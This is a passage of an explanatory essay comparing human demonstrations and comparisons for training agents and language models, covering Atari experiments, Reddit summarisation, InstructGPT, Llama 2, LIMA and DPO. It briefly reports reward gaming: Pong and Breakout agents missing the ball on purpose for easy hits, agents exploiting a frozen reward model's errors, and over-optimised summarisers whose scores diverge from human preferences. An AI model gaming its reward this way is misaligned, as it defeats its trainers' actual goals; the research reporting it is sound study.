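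Ibarz and colleagues call the Pong and Enduro results superhuman and point out that even perfect imitation couldn't have achieved them. That is true of imitating this player, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points and didn't finish ahead in any recorded game. They describe the player's Enduro performance as relatively poor. Agents that learned from comparisons alone got the same score in Pong and a higher one in Enduro, so the demonstrations contributed nothing to either result.

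Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent learned nothing from comparisons alone because it never reached anything interesting, so all its clips were equally bad. In Private Eye, comparisons also made the imitator much worse unless the software added automatic comparisons that favoured the demonstrations. In Breakout, these automatic comparisons made performance worse because the demonstrator never used the best tactic, sending the ball through a tunnel to the far side of the wall.

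In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agent trained on comparisons of short clips never learned to do this. It could earn more by shooting enemies until the air ran out than it lost from the small penalty for the end of a game. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more points than shooting enemies. But a comparison records only which clip is better, so an 11-point clip beats a 10-point clip in the same way a 100-point clip does.

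### What people's comparisons taught

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to make the comparisons, but ran each game only once this way. The agent did better with contractors than with the program only in Beam Rider. It did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were slips, which did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. Other answers reflected sensible ideas about good play that didn't match how the game was scored. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down clips in which the character died, though the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes missed the ball on purpose because the restart gave it an easy hit.

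Contractors also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising. This tended to trap the agent in repetitive behaviour around the places they had rewarded. Demonstrations guided exploration better because they showed the whole route. The scores in the table therefore overstate what nine hours of human judgement would achieve in the hardest games.

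### Adding up the hours

Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person makes 750 comparisons an hour, somewhat slower than the 2017 estimate. At that rate, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game, and 5.6 hours for all nine games.

Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Halving the comparisons saves about 4.5 hours, and an average set of demonstrations takes 37 minutes, so the demonstrations are worth buying unless an expert's hour costs more than about seven times a contractor's. The saving was larger in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons (2.9 hours of human time) did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations (nine hours).

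A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was often enough for a clear improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them. Demonstrations therefore seem to take little effort for the improvement they bring, if a demonstrator is available, though this calculation leaves out the time the game tester had spent learning to play. It also relies mostly on a program's comparisons, and if people's comparisons are less useful, reaching the same level takes more of them.

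Learning from comparisons also requires people to keep providing them as the agent trains. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Leike and colleagues used this experiment to illustrate how agents exploit errors in a reward model.

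The problem never persisted when the annotator kept making comparisons during training. A developer training another agent should therefore expect to collect more comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, reused the demonstrations from Hester and colleagues' experiments.

### Summaries by Reddit users

Language models offered a different test, since nearly everyone can write. On the discussion site Reddit, people who write long posts often add a short summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 123,000 posts with such summaries, which gave them a large set of free demonstrations. They first cloned these summaries. Labellers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, a reward model $r$ learned from them, and reinforcement learning trained the cloned model to maximise

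$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the post and $y$ the summary. The last term penalises the model for writing summaries that the clone would be unlikely to write. With $\beta=0.05$, making a summary ten times as likely as it would be under the clone reduces the reward by 0.12 points. The penalty keeps the model's summaries similar to the text that the labellers had judged. When Stiennon and colleagues trained an earlier version more aggressively to raise its reward model's scores, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

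Labellers preferred the final model's summaries to the Reddit users' 61% of the time, even though the model had only 1.3 billion parameters. They preferred the summaries from a clone ten times its size only 43% of the time. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries. Labellers also scored summaries out of seven, and gave this model full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a clone of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. Here the clone did almost as well as the people it copied but no better, as the ceiling argument predicts, and training on comparisons enabled the model to outperform them.

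However, the demonstrators were Reddit users summarising their own posts for other readers. The labellers had detailed instructions about what makes a good summary, regular feedback and a chat room where they could question the researchers. Part of the gap may exist because the labellers applied standards the Reddit users didn't know. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have had labellers spend a similar amount of time writing summaries for a model to imitate. They didn't run it because it would have been too expensive.

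The comparisons were expensive too, and took thousands of labeller hours to collect. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, about 25 times as long as judging a pair of Atari clips. Reinforcement learning for the larger model would have taken a single graphics processor about 320 days, though the work was spread over many. People also agreed less often about summaries than about games. Labellers and researchers chose the same summary 77% of the time, so by the formula above, a labeller's choice gave only about 0.22 bits of information about a researcher's.

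### When the same people write and judge

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair test, because one team of about 40 contractors both wrote the demonstrations and judged the model's answers. The researchers started with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and produced InstructGPT, which followed written instructions much better.

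The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 more prompts, which required no human answers or rankings.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The pairs aren't independent, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Nine answers can come in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, rather than the 36 bits that independent pairs could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, this overlap led the reward model to memorise them, so they trained it on all the pairs for one prompt at once.

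Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the cloned model's 73% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, the full size of GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. But InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as the clone's demonstrations, and it had extra training. Nobody tested how well the clone would have done if the contractors had spent their ranking time writing more demonstrations.

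Training on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, compared with 60 for the final model and 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. The final model took about 12 times as much computing as training on the demonstrations, but less than 2% as much as GPT-3's original training. The extra expense is small for a company that can afford to train a model of this size.

The cloned model was a strong baseline. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models beat the clone in only 27% and 30% of comparisons, though the clone had learned from just 13,000 prompts. The kind of task mattered more than the number of examples. Most of the public examples were questions with short, easily checked answers, whereas OpenAI's customers mainly wanted the model to write or brainstorm.

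The judges' habits affected the result, as they had in the Atari experiments. Contractors had instructions to reward humility about uncertain claims, and InstructGPT learned to hedge. Its response to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

A year later Meta shifted its spending much further towards comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on its chat models, reports 27,540 written demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration. The developers had started with millions of examples from other sources but got better results from fewer, more careful ones. Models trained on the work of different annotation companies also differed markedly in quality.

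The developers stopped buying demonstrations after examining 180 examples by hand. The cloned model's answers were often as good as the ones annotators had written, so the developers decided to have annotators spend more of their effort judging answers. In Leike and colleagues' terms, the model had roughly caught up with its demonstrators, at least on these examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises two reasons the developers gave for the success of comparisons. Annotators differ less in how they judge than in how they write, and they can recognise when an answer is better than any they could write themselves.

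The developers collected new comparisons of the latest models' answers every week to keep the reward model accurate. Many of the comparisons carried little information. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs where they considered one answer significantly more helpful, but on only 55% of the pairs they considered almost equal, which is barely better than guessing.

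### A thousand good examples

If cloned models soon write as well as annotators, better demonstrations might partly replace a million comparisons. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and 50 came from an existing collection of tasks. The researchers wrote answers for the other 200 in a consistent style.

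Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems:

| Other system | LIMA's answer as good or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The result for DaVinci003 is the most surprising, since OpenAI had trained that model with human comparisons. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its original training text, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style to use with users. If so, a few good demonstrations should be enough.

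The experiment can't isolate the effect of comparisons because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different language models, so LIMA's advantage might come from its original training. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour, and crowd workers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. A cleaner test would have been to train LIMA further on comparisons and measure the improvement.

LIMA's demonstrations also depended on human judgement. Zhou and colleagues took the most popular questions on the forum Stack Exchange and used the top answer to each if readers' votes had given it a score of at least 10. They picked stories by hand from among the most upvoted on Reddit. Thousands of people had in effect already compared the answers, and the model imitated the ones they preferred. In a test with a smaller model, training on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers lowered the score of its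 answers by half a point on a six-point scale. The researchers also describe writing varied prompts and detailed answers in a uniform style as laborious. LIMA needed only a thousand demonstrations, but each took much more effort than clicking on a preferred answer.

Later work limits how far the hypothesis extends. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares training a smaller model on LIMA's examples with training it on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task examples produced much better results on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a raw language model and a chat assistant lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but finds that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. A model evidently needs few demonstrations to learn the right tone, but it may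 need many more to learn a difficult skill.

### Practising on its own answers

InstructGPT differed from its cloned baseline in two ways. Its training used people's comparisons of answers, and the model practised by writing its own answers and receiving scores for them. Training on comparisons doesn't require this practice, which can also be combined with demonstrations.

| | Learns from stored examples | Also practises on its own answers |
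|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Cloning, as in LIMA | Adversarial imitation |
| Comparisons | Direct preference optimisation | Reward modelling, as in InstructGPT |

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified form, it treats the logarithm of an answer's probability as the answer's reward. The preference formula then becomes

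$$\hat P[y_1\succ y_2]=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)+\pi(y_2\mid x)},$$

and training changes the policy until this formula predicts people's choices. (The full version measures each probability relative to the starting model's.)

In theory, DPO should work as well as training a reward model first. Suppose a reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.6, so it expects a person to choose the first 80% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward plus its own randomness makes the first answer about four times ($e^{1.4}$) as likely as the second. Under the DPO formula, that policy also predicts an 80% preference for the first answer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and policy can express the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum. The model's practice answers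 contain no new human judgements, so training a reward model first cannot add information and may lose some.

In experiments, the detour through a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained a set of small language models on the Reddit summaries, using the same comparisons and training algorithm with and without practice. To practise, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst to serve as a new comparison. A stronger language model judged the results, and the policies that had practised led by 10 to 12 percentage points. The lead stayed about the same when the researchers used much less of the human data. Practice even improved a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons by DPO.

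Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a model's own answers are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how those answers help, since the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra practice makes the best policy easier to find, but nearly tripling the number of practice posts hardly improved the results.

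They think this happens because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to train a simple judge but not to learn every word a good writer would choose. Training a policy against that judge then restricts the search to policies it scores highly, while DPO does not restrict the search this way. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

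If this explanation is right, practice should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the model had to summarise a post in two words, practice improved the results by about one point at most. In the other test, the score measured how closely a summary matched the wording of a hidden reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference to give that score, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Practice brought no improvement. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, and their experiments cover only summarisation with fairly small models. But the results support Leike and colleagues' assumption that evaluation is easier than production, and the explanation gives a reason why that should make a difference even when nobody supplies new data.

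The same reasoning applies to demonstrations, as long as something can score the practice answers. Swamy and colleagues analysed a method that trains a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer of its own. They proved that the simplest form of this method changes the model, on average, exactly as cloning does. The model's own answers add nothing because lowering all their probabilities equally has no effect when they must still add up to 1. A separately trained judge can help. In Bou and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, practising against a judge worked much better than cloning the same reference answers.

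Some of InstructGPT's advantage over its cloned baseline may therefore come from practice rather than from the comparisons. None of these teams tried all four combinations with the same people working the same number of hours, so how much each contributed is unknown.
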